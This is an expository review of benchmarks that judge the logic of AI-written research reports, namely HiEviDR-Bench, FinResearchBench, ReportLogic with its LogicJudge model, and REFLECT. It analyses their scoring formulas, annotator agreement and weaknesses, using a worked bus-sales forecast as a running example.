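Every arrow means that one node supports the next. The arrows never form a loop, so no statement can support itself, even indirectly. Graphs for easy questions average 5 to 8 nodes, and those for hard questions average 9 to 17, in up to four layers.

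The paper's worked example is about GenDiE, a method for training language models to stay faithful to their sources. The question is how scoring its own sentences contributes to GenDiE's results on two tests, and how checking answers in real time could make it more reliable. The evidence is a passage on self-scoring, a table of results and a passage on real-time checks. In the graph, three claims follow from these items, and the answer combines them.

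Even this example has faults. One claim ranks GenDiE first on every measure in the table, but GPT-4o scores higher on one measure of correctness, 47.21 to 45.75. The answer also states that real-time checks would complement GenDiE, although none of the three items reports testing the two together. A report that avoided these faults would match the reference less closely.

### From 30,000 instances to 2,000 questions

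Sun, Peng and colleagues built each graph before its question. They picked a random passage or image from Wikipedia or from a set of arXiv papers, and retrieved related items until they had 10 to 25 candidates. A language model chose evidence from these, derived claims and wrote a conclusion. A model then wrote a question and a standard answer from the finished graph.

| Stage | Instances left |
|---|---|
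| Automatic generation | 30,000 |
| Rules on structure, such as one conclusion per graph and no unused evidence | 12,853 |
| A judge model's check of the logic and of whether the answer fits the question | 3,407 |
| Human validation and final selection | 2,000 |

The final set has 500 questions for each combination of source (Wikipedia or arXiv) and format (text only or text with images).

Two annotators checked the questions, answers, claims and links in the reference graphs. Their kappa was 0.83 on whether to accept a whole graph and 1.00 on the links from claims to answers. Both figures are far higher than the 0.10 that RubricAtlas found for missing inferential steps, but the task was much easier because every step was already written out and two filters had removed most of the bad graphs. For this benchmark, people judged only the inferences in the reference graphs.

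### Five scores and three gates

Each report gets five scores of up to 20 points. The judge is an open-weight Qwen model that can read images as well as text.

| Score | What it measures | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Focus, breadth, depth, lack of repetition, evidential support, and fit between images and text | None |
| Traceability | How much of the graph's evidence the system finds and cites, and how much irrelevant material it leaves out | None |
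| Citation | How well the report uses each evidence item in the graph | The report cites relevant evidence |
| Claim | How fully and clearly the report covers each claim in the graph | The cited evidence adequately supports the claim |
| Answer | How well the conclusion matches the standard answer | The report supports all required claims |

A report that fails a gate gets zero for that score and for every later one.

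The judge gives each report six marks from 1 to 5, and their average becomes a report score out of 20. A score of 19 means an average mark of about 4.8. The formula printed for this score must contain a mistake, because it can't produce more than 4 points and the published scores are all above 17.

The traceability score is

20 × (2a + b + c) / 4

where a is the share of the graph's evidence that the system found, b is the share it cited, and c is the share of irrelevant items it left out. Suppose the graph has eight evidence items. A system that finds six, cites four and leaves out nine of ten irrelevant items gets 20 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = 14.5. A system that finds nothing useful but also cites nothing irrelevant still gets 5.

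The citation and claim scores are averages over all the relevant nodes in the graph, and a missing node counts as zero. If a graph has four claims and a report covers two of them with average marks of 4 out of 5, its claim score is 20 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 8. Because two required claims are missing, the report gets zero for its answer, even if the answer is exactly right.

For the claim score, the judge checks whether the report covers each reference claim clearly, in context and in enough detail. For the answer score, it compares the conclusion with the standard answer. The instructions for these scores don't tell the judge to check whether the conclusion follows from the claims. The claim gate does test an inference, because it requires evidence to support a claim. But the published instructions don't cover the gates, so readers can't tell how strictly the judge applies this test.

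### Results

Sixteen models wrote reports in two ways. In the simpler one, the model received the results of a single search. In the "deep research" version, it planned the report and could refine its searches over up to three rounds. Every model used the same procedure, so the Grok-4.5 results describe xAI's model in that procedure, not xAI's own research product. The table gives five of the 32 Wikipedia results.

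| Model and method | Report | Traceability | Citation | Claim | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.5, deep research | 19.00 | 9.87 | 9.21 | 5.40 | 2.94 | 46.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, deep research | 19.33 | 9.63 | 8.40 | 5.18 | 2.60 | 45.13 |
| Grok-4.5, single search | 18.66 | 9.43 | 6.61 | 3.90 | 2.22 | 40.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, deep research | 19.07 | 9.11 | 6.70 | 3.87 | 1.61 | 40.35 |
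| MiniCPM-V-4.5, single search | 17.63 | 8.72 | 4.01 | 2.50 | 0.99 | 33.84 |

Across both sources, report scores ranged from 17.5 to 19.8. No model scored above 5.40 for claims or 2.94 for answers, and only 3.8% to 11.5% of samples passed the answer gate. Sun, Peng and colleagues conclude that models are much better at writing a fluent report than at building supported claims and reaching a grounded conclusion. They say models fail mainly at identifying the key evidence and forming intermediate claims.

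Grok-4.5's deep research result has the highest Wikipedia total, and its scores fall at every stage. The judge gave its reports nearly perfect marks for quality. Since uncited evidence counts as zero, its citation score of 9.21 out of 20 means that Grok cited at least 46% of the graphs' evidence on average. Its traceability score of 9.87 is consistent with finding and citing 46% of this evidence and leaving out 59% of the irrelevant items. The claim score is 27% of the maximum, and the answer score is 15%.

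### What the gates do to the averages

Grok's average of 2.94 out of 20 includes a zero for every report that failed a gate, whatever its answer was, so it is not a mark for the answers.

In the published figures, Grok's answer score with deep research averages (2.94 + 1.17) / 2 = 2.06 across Wikipedia and arXiv. If no more than 11.5% of its reports passed the answer gate, those that passed must have averaged at least about 2.06 / 0.115 = 17.9 out of 20. So the judge usually found the answers it scored very good. The procedure skips the other answers, partly to save on calls to the judge, so they could have been just as good or completely wrong.

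The gates would produce low averages even for a system that always answered correctly. If it wrote 100 reports with perfect answers but covered every reference claim in only ten, its average answer score would be 2. Grok may reason badly, but the fall from 19.00 to 2.94 isn't evidence that it does.

Publishing the answer scores without the gates would settle much of this. *SIN-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can trace evidence through long scientific papers, has a similar principle, "No Evidence, No Score". But it always reports answer accuracy separately, so readers can tell a wrong answer from a correct one that lacks evidence.

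Comparing models with each other is safer, because the same gates apply to all of them. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored slightly higher than Grok for report quality (19.07 against 19.00), but Grok scored much higher on the graph-based measures of claims (5.40 against 3.87) and answers (2.94 against 1.61). Grok may have reasoned better, or it may have covered more of the points that the reference happens to include.

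### A sound argument by another route

A language model built each graph from 10 to 25 items, and the graph records one route to an answer. The Wikipedia collection has about 30 million text items, many of which must overlap. A report that supports the same claim with a different passage gets no credit for finding or citing the reference evidence.

Sun, Peng and colleagues soften this a little by counting an unlisted item as irrelevant only if its wording has little in common with the question. A report therefore rarely loses points for citing a related but unlisted source, but it doesn't gain any either, and a report that cites only such sources could fail the first gate.

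An older benchmark shows how large this problem can be. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021), models had to arrange given facts into a proof of an answer to a science question. When the researchers compared each proof with a single reference tree, 35.6% counted as fully correct, but human raters judged 58% of a sample of 50 to be correct. Many of the rejected proofs used the right facts but grouped them differently, for example by combining two facts and then adding a third, where the reference combined all three at once.

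Differences in grouping affect HiEviDR-Bench less, because its judge looks for the claims in the text and doesn't compare the shapes of two graphs. Its questions also come from the graphs, which limits how far a good answer can differ from them. But a research report can draw on different facts from the reference, while the proofs in the easiest version of the 2021 test started from the same facts. The 22-point gap is a reason to be cautious about reference graphs in general, but it can't be used as an estimate for HiEviDR-Bench.

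Experts can improve the reference without removing the problem. For *Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 very demanding questions, experts refined the graphs that AI systems had drafted. Its score for logical consistency is

share of conclusions with an unbroken chain of evidence × share of the graph covered

A report that supports four of its five conclusions but covers only half of the graph gets a logic score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A longer report that also supports 80% of its conclusions but covers 90% of the graph gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, nearly double, although its logic is no better.

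### FinResearchBench: extracting the argument from the report

The alternative is to start from the report and work out its argument. *FinResearchBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this a year earlier for financial research, with 70 questions of seven types.

A language model converts each report into a logic tree, whose nodes are either arguments, such as forecasts and interpretations, or evidence, such as figures and events. The model must preserve the report's structure and add nothing. A model then judges whether the nodes below each argument support it. This second step tests inference directly and needs no reference answer.

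Unfortunately, little of this test reaches the published score. The final score is the average of ten scores, and those with formulas reward the tree's shape or the length of its sections:

- *Width* is 33.33 × (average number of nodes directly below an argument − 1), up to 100.
- *Depth* is 0.4 × 25 × (number of levels − 2) + 0.6 × 40 × (average level of the lowest nodes − 1.5), with each part capped at 100 before weighting.
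- *Information density* depends on the number of nodes and the share that are evidence.

Treated as a tree, the first paragraph of the bus report has the forecast on level 1 and the four facts on level 2. Its width score is 33.33 × 3, or 100, and its depth score is 0.6 × 40 × 0.5 = 12. Inserting a sentence that adds no information, "Conditions are therefore favorable", between the facts and the forecast raises the depth score to 46 and lowers the width score to 50. Neither score depends on whether the facts support the forecast.

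One of the ten scores is for logical consistency, but a language model assigns it using a rubric, and none of the published formulas uses the verdicts from the second step. Human experts' reports scored 90.98, and those of the three best AI systems scored between 88.58 and 90.64. Either the systems' arguments were nearly as consistent as the experts', or the language model's scores didn't reflect the difference.

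The test of the extraction step is also weak. Sun, Zhang and colleagues took 100 reports that a system had written from known trees, extracted trees from the reports and compared them with the originals. The average similarity was 0.72 out of 1, rising to 0.83 for trees of 25 to 50 nodes. But the comparison covered only the number of nodes, the average depth and the average width, so two trees could match perfectly while containing different arguments.

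The team's successor benchmark, by Luan and colleagues, replaced the tree with yes-or-no checks. *CompareDR* later returned to extracted graphs, but it isn't clear how much the graphs help. In a test that replaced them with summaries and also withheld the fact-checking results from the final comparison, the method agreed with the human reviewer on only two fewer of the 80 pairs.

### The bus report as a graph

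In the diagram below, square brackets mark claims that the forecast depends on but the bus report never states. Solid arrows show links the report asserts, broken arrows show missing links, and the X marks a contradiction.

```
Sales 10,000, then 12,000 - -> [20% growth continues] - -> 24,000 in 2028

State funds charging      - ->
                               [6 extra points a year] - -> 24,000 in 2028
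Battery prices fell 10%   - ->

Renewal every 12 years    ---> Growth at most 15%     --X-- 24,000 in 2028
```

The first missing claim extrapolates from the growth in the sales figures, but the second has no basis in the text. Even the inference shown by the solid arrow lacks a warrant.

HiEviDR-Bench's score for this report would depend on the reference graph. Suppose the reference conclusion is that steady 20% growth would bring sales to about 20,700, and the growth rate is a required claim. The bus report never states that rate, so it would rightly fail the answer gate. But if a language model had built the reference around the claims "policy is favorable" and "costs are falling", with 24,000 as the answer, an expanded bus report could pass every gate. The better-argued forecast of 20,700 would then get a low answer score or none.

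A judge that works from the report's own tree doesn't depend on such a reference. It could find that the four facts don't support 24,000, even if 24,000 were the standard answer. But it can't easily spot relevant evidence the report leaves out, such as sales in a country that had tried the same policy. A good reference graph could include that evidence.

Both methods have trouble with the contradiction. HiEviDR-Bench's arrows can only show support, and FinResearchBench checks each argument against the nodes below it. If the 15% limit is on a separate branch, neither structure connects it to the forecast as an objection. *CompareDR*'s graphs could make that connection because they have links for objections.

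When all arrows mean the same thing, readers also can't tell which reasons depend on each other. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) distinguishes linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent ones, which support it independently. The two bracketed claims are linked, because 20% growth reaches 24,000 only with the six extra points. If either claim is unsupported, the forecast fails, but a count of supported claims would still give the report half credit.

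Missing claims cause a further difficulty. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) warns that a graph is incomplete and may mislead if it omits unstated premises, and it uses a language model to add them. This helps to show what an argument needs, but if the program then treated an added premise such as "6 extra points a year" as part of the report, it would repair a step that a judge should question. *CompareDR* handles this more carefully by marking every link that the model had to reconstruct.

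## ReportLogic: comparing reports on logic alone

In ReportLogic, annotators read two reports on the same question and decide which has the better logic. The benchmark doesn't use reference graphs like those in HiEviDR-Bench. Zhao and colleagues posted it in January 2026 and presented it that July at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

ReportLogic measures whether a reader can audit a report, which means tracing how it gets from the question to its conclusion, understanding each step, and verifying that the conclusion rests on the support given. It doesn't score whether the facts are true or how well the report reads.

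### Three layers and eight dimensions

The scheme has one layer each for tracing, understanding and verifying, with eight dimensions in all. The failures in the table are invented examples from a report on whether a town library should close on Mondays.

| Layer | Dimension | What a good report does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-logic (trace) | Task alignment and claim clarity | Answers the question with a clear position | It describes the library's history and never takes a position on Mondays. |
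| | Global coherence | Gives every section a role in the argument | A long section on the building's architecture has no bearing on the conclusion. |
| | Internal consistency | Keeps numbers, definitions and positions compatible | Monday visitors number 40 on page 2 and 400 on page 9. |
| Expositional logic (understand) | Concept introduction and logical transition | Gives background before it uses a new idea | It recommends a "hub model" without explaining the term. |
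| | Local coherence | Makes each passage build on the one before | "Moreover" joins a paragraph on heating bills to one on children's books. |
| Structural logic (verify) | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Gives specific evidence that bears on the claim | One quiet Monday in August is the only evidence that Mondays are quiet. |
| | Warrants and causal reasoning | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | "Wages have risen, so the library should close on Mondays." |
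| | Qualifiers and counterpoints | States limits and deals with objections | It promises that closing will inconvenience nobody. |

The structural layer follows Toulmin's model and covers most of the errors between evidence and conclusion. Other dimensions go beyond logical quality. A report can explain its terms well and answer the question directly even if its argument fails. Explaining terms is mainly a matter of clarity, and answering directly resembles instruction following in RACE.

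An annotator chooses the better report or declares a tie on each of the eight dimensions, then makes an overall choice. No formula connects the eight verdicts to the overall one. This avoids arbitrary weights, but it also makes it impossible to calculate how much a missing warrant affects the overall choice.

### Questions, reports and annotators

ReportLogic's questions come from existing research benchmarks, including DeepResearch Bench, and from two question-and-answer sites, Zhihu in Chinese and Quora in English. GPT-5 kept only questions that need outside sources and a long answer with several parts. It also rejected questions about politics and government, so the benchmark doesn't test how well models argue about public policy.

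Four models, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, wrote a report on each question from material that a search program had retrieved. Four reports form six pairs, which explains the numbers of pairs that people labeled:

| Source of questions | Questions | Labeled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | 17 | 102 |
| Zhihu | 195 | 1,170 |
| Quora | 50 | 300 |
| Total | 262 | 1,572 |

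The pairs are not independent, because every report appears in three of them and one odd question affects six pairs. The 102 pairs from research benchmarks therefore contain much less information than 102 separate questions would.

All four models received the same writing instructions. Reports in English had to be at least 3,000 words of continuous prose, without lists or tables. The instructions also required explicit transitions between sections and an explanation of "why and how" for every major point.

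Zhao and colleagues recruited 25 annotators with at least a master's degree in a field such as linguistics, philosophy or technical writing, and paid about $28 for each pair. Three annotators labeled each pair independently, and the majority decided. If all three disagreed, an expert in evaluating arguments settled the label. The annotators were practiced at reading arguments but usually weren't specialists in the reports' subjects. They could notice a missing mechanism in a market report more easily than a wrong one.

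### A rubric for every pair

Most benchmarks use criteria that apply to every report on a question. In ReportLogic, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads the question and both reports, then writes new criteria for that pair. For each dimension, it writes a question that compares the reports, examples of a good and a bad answer, and a hint about where to look.

The sample rubric is for reports on whether a carbon tax reduces emissions. To compare evidence, annotators judge which report gives more specific support for the claim that it does and explains how the support justifies it. The good example cites data from particular countries and explains how the tax changes firms' incentives, while the bad example merely asserts that the tax works. Annotators check that each rubric makes sense before using it, and Claude rewrites any they reject.

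For the bus report, a useful question on warrants would be "Which report better explains why growth would rise from 20% to the 26% a year that doubling by 2028 requires?" An annotator who reads this will look for the missing step, but Claude has already done the hardest part by calculating the 26%. If Claude skipped the arithmetic, it might write "Which report better explains how charging stations affect sales?", and annotators could easily miss that the forecast doesn't fit the sales figures.

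### How often the annotators agreed

To test the rubrics, three trained annotators compared 200 pairs of reports under three conditions: without a rubric, with general definitions of the eight dimensions, and with the rubric for each pair. The table gives their agreement on the overall choice. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Rubric | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Chance agreement |
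|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 0.37 | 53% |
| General | 78.73% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Specific to the pair | 81.70% | 0.71 | 37% |

The last column follows from the other two. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

chance agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

which for the first row is (0.7011 − 0.37) / 0.63 = 0.53.

Judging by this column, only about half of the jump in kappa from 0.37 to 0.67 comes from annotators agreeing more often, and the rest comes from a different mix of labels. Without a rubric, chance agreement was 53%, which is possible only if one of the three labels (first report, second report or tie) accounted for more than half of the verdicts. With a rubric, it was 36%, close to the 33% minimum for three labels, so the verdicts were spread much more evenly. Kappa without a rubric would have been 0.53 if chance agreement had also been 36%, since (0.70 − 0.36)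 / 0.64 = 0.53.

That change may still be an improvement. If the common label was "tie", the rubric helped people find differences between the reports. If it was "first report", the rubric may have reduced a habit of preferring whichever report came first. Readers can't tell from the published figures which label it was.

The further gain from 0.67 to 0.71 is small. With three annotators, each pair of reports gives three comparisons between annotators, so 200 pairs give 600. Using a separate rubric for each pair of reports added about 18 agreements in total, and a second trial might not show the same gain.

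Agreement also varied by dimension:

| Dimension | Kappa, general rubric | Kappa, rubric for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment and claim clarity | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Concept introduction and logical transition | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Local coherence | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Warrants and causal reasoning | 0.73 | 0.73 |
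| Qualifiers and counterpoints | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The result for warrants is far better than the 0.10 that RubricAtlas found when two LLM judges looked for missing inferential steps. But those judges had to find faults in one report at a time, while ReportLogic's annotators only had to choose the report with the better reasoning. People can agree that one report explains more than another even if they disagree about whether it explains enough.

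Annotators agreed least on internal consistency. Even with a rubric written for the pair, they didn't reliably agree on which report contradicted itself less. This is surprising, because a contradiction should be one of the easiest faults to prove. But it may be hard to find, since the two statements can be thousands of words apart and one annotator may notice them while another doesn't. Kappa would also be lower if most pairs had no visible contradiction, because most verdicts would then be ties.

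### Does the rubric reveal quality or steer the annotators?

High agreement shows that annotators gave the same answer, but that answer may be wrong, for example if they all followed the same misleading hint.

People tend to follow a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. When the workers labeled the excerpts unaided, a majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. Grading GPT-4 against these influenced labels instead of the unaided ones made it appear far more accurate, raising its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.47 to 0.79. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a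 model also rose, from 43.9% to 71.5%, once they saw its suggestions.

ReportLogic's annotators saw questions and examples, which influence judgment less than suggested verdicts would. But Claude writes the examples after reading both reports. If the good example describes what one report does and the bad example describes what the other does, the rubric effectively shows annotators which report to prefer.

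The general rubric helps to separate these effects because its definitions are the same for every pair of reports. It had already raised kappa to 0.67, so hints about particular reports can explain little of the agreement. Most of the agreement seems to come from a shared definition of good logic. That definition also steers annotators, but any scoring scheme needs one, because otherwise one annotator may reward detail while another rewards a clear structure.

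Another concern about the tests of LLM judges is that some of their agreement with human labels could come from people and models following the same rubrics. Zhao and colleagues found that the judges matched the labels most often when they had the rubric for each pair, and the annotators had used those same rubrics to produce the labels.

*CompareDR* tested OpenRS, which also has a model write new criteria for every pair, against the preferences of a human reviewer who had not seen the criteria. OpenRS matched the reviewer's overall preference on 63 of 80 pairs, while GPT-5.5 matched it on 67 when it simply read both reports. *CompareDR* therefore did not find the advantage that Zhao and colleagues found. However, a gap of four pairs is too small to show that such criteria make judgments worse, and the reviewer was judging overall quality, not only logic.

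A stronger test would give annotators pairs of reports in which one has a known fault, and measure whether the rubric helps them find it. Zhao and colleagues tested LLM judges on deliberately altered reports, but their trial with human annotators had no known correct answers.

### Training LogicJudge

At $28 a pair, human annotation is too expensive for routine use. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained LogicJudge, an open model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, to make the same comparisons. They kept the human labels for testing and trained it on the verdicts of other models:

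1. **Collecting verdicts.** Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) compared each pair of training reports with the help of its rubric. The researchers kept a pair only if all three chose the same overall result.
2. **Swapping the order.** The models judged the remaining pairs again with the reports in reverse order. If the preferred report changed, the researchers dropped the pair. This left 29,712 pairs for training.
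3. **Supervised training.** LogicJudge learned to reproduce the models' written evaluations, with a verdict and a reason for each dimension and an overall verdict at the end.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** LogicJudge produced several evaluations of the same pair, and a reward made the better ones more likely in the future.

The example values for the reward are −1 for an evaluation in the wrong format, −0.5 for a wrong overall verdict and +1 for a correct one. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the others for the same pair:

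advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four evaluations earn 1, 1, −0.5 and −1, their average is 0.125 and their standard deviation is about 0.89. The two correct evaluations each get an advantage of about 0.98, the wrong one gets −0.70, and the badly formatted one gets −1.26.

This reward doesn't depend on the reasons LogicJudge gives. An evaluation that picks the right winner because of a contradiction that doesn't exist gets the same reward as one that finds the real fault. Supervised training teaches LogicJudge to imitate sensible reasons, but the last stage of training doesn't directly reward accurate ones.

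The filters also favor easy cases. Three models are most likely to agree when one report is clearly better, so LogicJudge's training data contains few close comparisons. A mistake that all three models make consistently would pass both filters.

### Agreement with people

Zhao and colleagues counted a judge as correct only if it picked the same winner as the annotators in both orders. On pairs with a winner, a judge that always picked the first report would score 0%, and one that flipped a coin each time would score about 25%. The table compares LogicJudge with five of the 16 other models and with a majority vote of its three teachers.

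| Judge | Research benchmarks | Zhihu | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.50% | 75.00% | 73.00% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.53% | 71.70% | 69.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.63% | 74.00% | 70.00% |
| GPT-5 | 62.75% | 71.60% | 70.33% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.76% | 64.00% | 68.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.63% | 70.77% | 34.00% |
| Vote of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.67% | 73.57% | 71.31% |

LogicJudge narrowly came first on all three sets. On the research benchmarks, it judged 76 of 102 pairs correctly, one more than Qwen3-Max. It led the next-best judge by about 12 pairs out of 1,170 on Zhihu and about 5 out of 300 on Quora. The most useful result is that a fairly small open model can match much larger ones on this task.

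LogicJudge can outperform its own teachers, and one likely reason is that its verdicts are more stable. The second filter removed every pair on which the teachers changed their verdicts, and the test then rewards judges for being consistent. LogicJudge's advantage may come only from being less sensitive to the order of the reports, rather than from being better at recognizing a good argument.

All the judges in this comparison are now older models. The newest were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whereas *CompareDR* was scoring reports by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 in November 2026. The table therefore doesn't show whether a current model would still lose to LogicJudge.

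### The leaderboard

Zhao and colleagues next had the same 16 models write reports and used LogicJudge to compare every pair of reports on each question. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won, excluding ties. The results below are for the Zhihu questions, the largest set.

| Model | Overall | Internal consistency | Evidence | Warrants | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
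| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 76% | 69% | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 72% | 58% | 77% | 88% |
| o3 | 69% | 63% | 80% | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 66% | 47% | 64% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44% | 48% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen-Max | 7% | 9% | 13% | 7% | 14% |

No model led on everything. GPT-5 was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at stating limits and handling objections, but Gemini won more often overall. Longer reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "thinking" version won only 64% of its comparisons.

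For all 16 models, the overall win rate is within four points of the win rate for warrants, as one would hope from a judge of logic. But it is also within five points of the win rate for local coherence. LogicJudge may have assessed the reasoning carefully, or its scores on most dimensions may reflect a general impression.

LogicJudge's training raises a separate problem, because it scores reports from the three models it learned from, and those models took the top three places on the Quora questions. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from one of three larger models, then used the larger models as judges. In four of six comparisons, the judges clearly favored the small models trained on their own text, with win rates 16% to 28% above the average of the two judges involved. The roles are reversed for LogicJudge, which learned from the models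 it scores, but it could have picked up their preferences in much the same way.

The teachers may simply have written the best reports. The human labels can't show whether they did, because the annotators read only reports by DeepSeek-V3, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. Nobody checked LogicJudge's verdicts against human opinion for the models at the top of the leaderboard.

### Three ways a report loses

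Zhao and colleagues also read reports that lost often and found three recurring faults. They give examples but don't report how common the faults are.

**Shares that add up to more than 100%.** One report divided China's households into nine social strata:

| Stratum | Share of households in the report |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% (3.2 million) |
| 3 | 10% (32 million) |
| 4 | 45% (144 million) |
| 5 | "the lower half of 75%" (80 million) |
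| 6 to 9 | 25% |

If 1% is 3.2 million households, there are 320 million in total, so the 80 million in stratum 5 are 25% of them. The shares then add up to 106%, even before counting stratum 1. If "the lower half of 75%" means 37.5%, the total is 118.5%, and stratum 5 should have 120 million households instead of 80 million.

Each share could look reasonable to someone who checks one sentence at a time. The fault appears only when the shares are added up, and even then the sum could be defended if some strata overlap. The report could resolve this by explaining whether they do and then giving a total. A simple program could also add up the shares, more dependably than annotators whose agreement reaches a kappa of 0.42.

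**Factors without a way to weigh them.** Another question was how to think about quitting a job for a fully funded PhD at Princeton. The report first covers living costs, travel and lost income, and advises the reader to make a budget. The next paragraph begins "From a career development perspective" and turns to academic networks, reputation and salaries. The report never explains how the costs should affect the decision.

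The opening phrase makes the change of subject sound like a step in the argument, but deleting it would remove none of the reasoning. The writing instructions may have contributed, since they required explicit transitions even where there was no logical connection to express.

The report could have given conditional advice instead of a list, even though its author doesn't know the reader's finances or ambitions. For example, it could have said, "If your savings cover the gap between the stipend and your expenses, you can afford the lost income, and the choice depends on whether the career you want requires a doctorate." This advice uses the first paragraph as a premise for the second and leaves the decision to the reader.

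**Causes without a mechanism.** The third report is about the market for cell lysis devices, which break cells open so that laboratories can extract their contents. It attributes rising demand to progress in research, the growth of the biomedical industry and better technology, but doesn't explain how any of these plausible causes leads a laboratory to buy a device.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a chain of reasoning that would fill the gap. A growing industry has more samples to process, so it has to break open more cells. Existing devices reach their capacity, so laboratories buy more devices. A reader could look up or dispute each step.

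For technology, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A device that handles twice as many samples might open up new uses, or it might let a laboratory buy one machine instead of two. The model left out the mechanism despite instructions to explain "why and how" for every major point, so a general request for one isn't enough.

### The bus report against its own rewrite

ReportLogic always compares two reports, so the bus report needs an opponent. The natural choice is the rewritten forecast of about 20,700 sales from the first section. A careful annotator might decide as follows:

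| Dimension | Better version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment and claim clarity | Tie | The original gives one definite number, while the rewrite makes the base year clear. |
| Global coherence | Rewrite | The original's later paragraph undermines its conclusion. |
| Internal consistency | Rewrite | A 15% limit on growth rules out 24,000 sales. |
| Concept introduction and logical transition | Tie | Neither explains how the renewal cycle affects growth. |
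| Local coherence | Rewrite | The original goes from the twelve-year cycle straight to "therefore". |
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Rewrite, narrowly | One year of growth is weak evidence for 20,700 and weaker still for 24,000. |
| Warrants and causal reasoning | Rewrite | It states the assumption that connects past sales to the forecast. |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | Rewrite | It gives two conditions and a "probably". |

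The rewrite wins on six dimensions and ties on two. Each major fault in the bus report has its own dimension, so an annotator who goes through the dimensions one by one is much more likely to find it.

The result of any pairwise comparison depends on which reports are compared. The bus report could win against a copy of itself that lacks the sentence on the 15% limit, although neither version supports the figure of 24,000 sales.

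A report can also win a comparison with invented facts. Suppose a third version reads: "The state is funding 300 charging stations. Each station leads operators to buy 40 more buses a year. Sales will therefore rise by 12,000, to 24,000." The arithmetic is correct, the evidence is specific and the warrant is explicit. If both figures are invented, the forecast is worthless, but LogicJudge is instructed not to assess facts. This version could beat the honest rewrite on evidence and warrants, and might win overall despite having no qualifiers. ReportLogic therefore needs a separate factual check, such as the one in ReportBench.

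LogicJudge can reject both reports, because its verdicts include "both good" and "both bad". The annotators had only a single option for ties, though, so the agreement figures don't show whether LogicJudge uses "both bad" correctly. The leaderboard also leaves out ties. A model could win 83% of its comparisons without writing any report whose conclusion follows from its evidence.

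## REFLECT and related tests: whether automated judges notice a broken argument

ReportLogic, RACE and most of the other methods described so far rely on an LLM judge that their developers checked against human judgments. But a judge that misses a broken argument can still agree with people who also miss it. A more direct test is to introduce one known flaw into a report and see whether its score falls.

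*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this with 472 pairs of texts. The benchmark, released in May, is the broadest such test of judges for deep research systems so far.

### How REFLECT tests a judge

In 200 of the pairs, the texts are finished reports, taken from DeepResearch Bench and from an open research system, DR Tulu. The other 272 pairs are research records, which log a system's searches and intermediate reasoning. A language model introduced one fault into one passage or step of each text and left the rest alone. The reports have seven types of fault:

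| Fault | Pairs | What is wrong with the altered report |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 28 | It skips or skims a key part of the question. |
| Topical misalignment | 30 | It drifts away from the question. |
| Citation groundedness | 26 | A citation is wrong or doesn't support its claim. |
| Evidence omission | 28 | It states an important claim without enough support. |
| Fabrication | 29 | It presents something false or invented as fact. |
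| Expression quality | 30 | The language is awkward, repetitive or incorrect. |
| Incoherence | 29 | It has a contradiction, a reasoning gap, an unclear transition or poor organization. |

Only two types, evidence omission and incoherence, come close to testing logical quality, and together they account for 57 of the 200 pairs. No type covers only missing warrants.

Two people with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked every pair and confirmed that the altered text contained the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other serious problem. Their agreement (a kappa of 0.86) shows that the faults are real. But they saw the two versions side by side with the changes highlighted, so it doesn't show whether someone reading a whole report would notice the faults. There is no human score to compare the automated judges with.

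Some of the faults are tiny. In one report on differential equations, the only change is "admit" instead of "admits", and a sensible editor could give both versions the same mark. Other faults are serious. A report on vehicle routing recommends one way of modeling congestion when traffic is predictable and another when the fleet itself slows the traffic. The altered version swaps the two recommendations and reads just as well, but anyone who followed it would choose the wrong model.

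### Why 50% is not the chance level

In the main test, the judge scores the two versions separately. It succeeds only if

score of the original > score of the altered version

so a tie counts as a failure. Suppose the original is the rewritten forecast of about 20,700 buses and the altered version is the bus report. A judge that gives one mark out of 10 might give both an 8, which is a failure. If it instead gives four marks out of 5, and lowers only the one for synthesis from 4 to 3, the averages are 4.00 and 3.75, which is a success.

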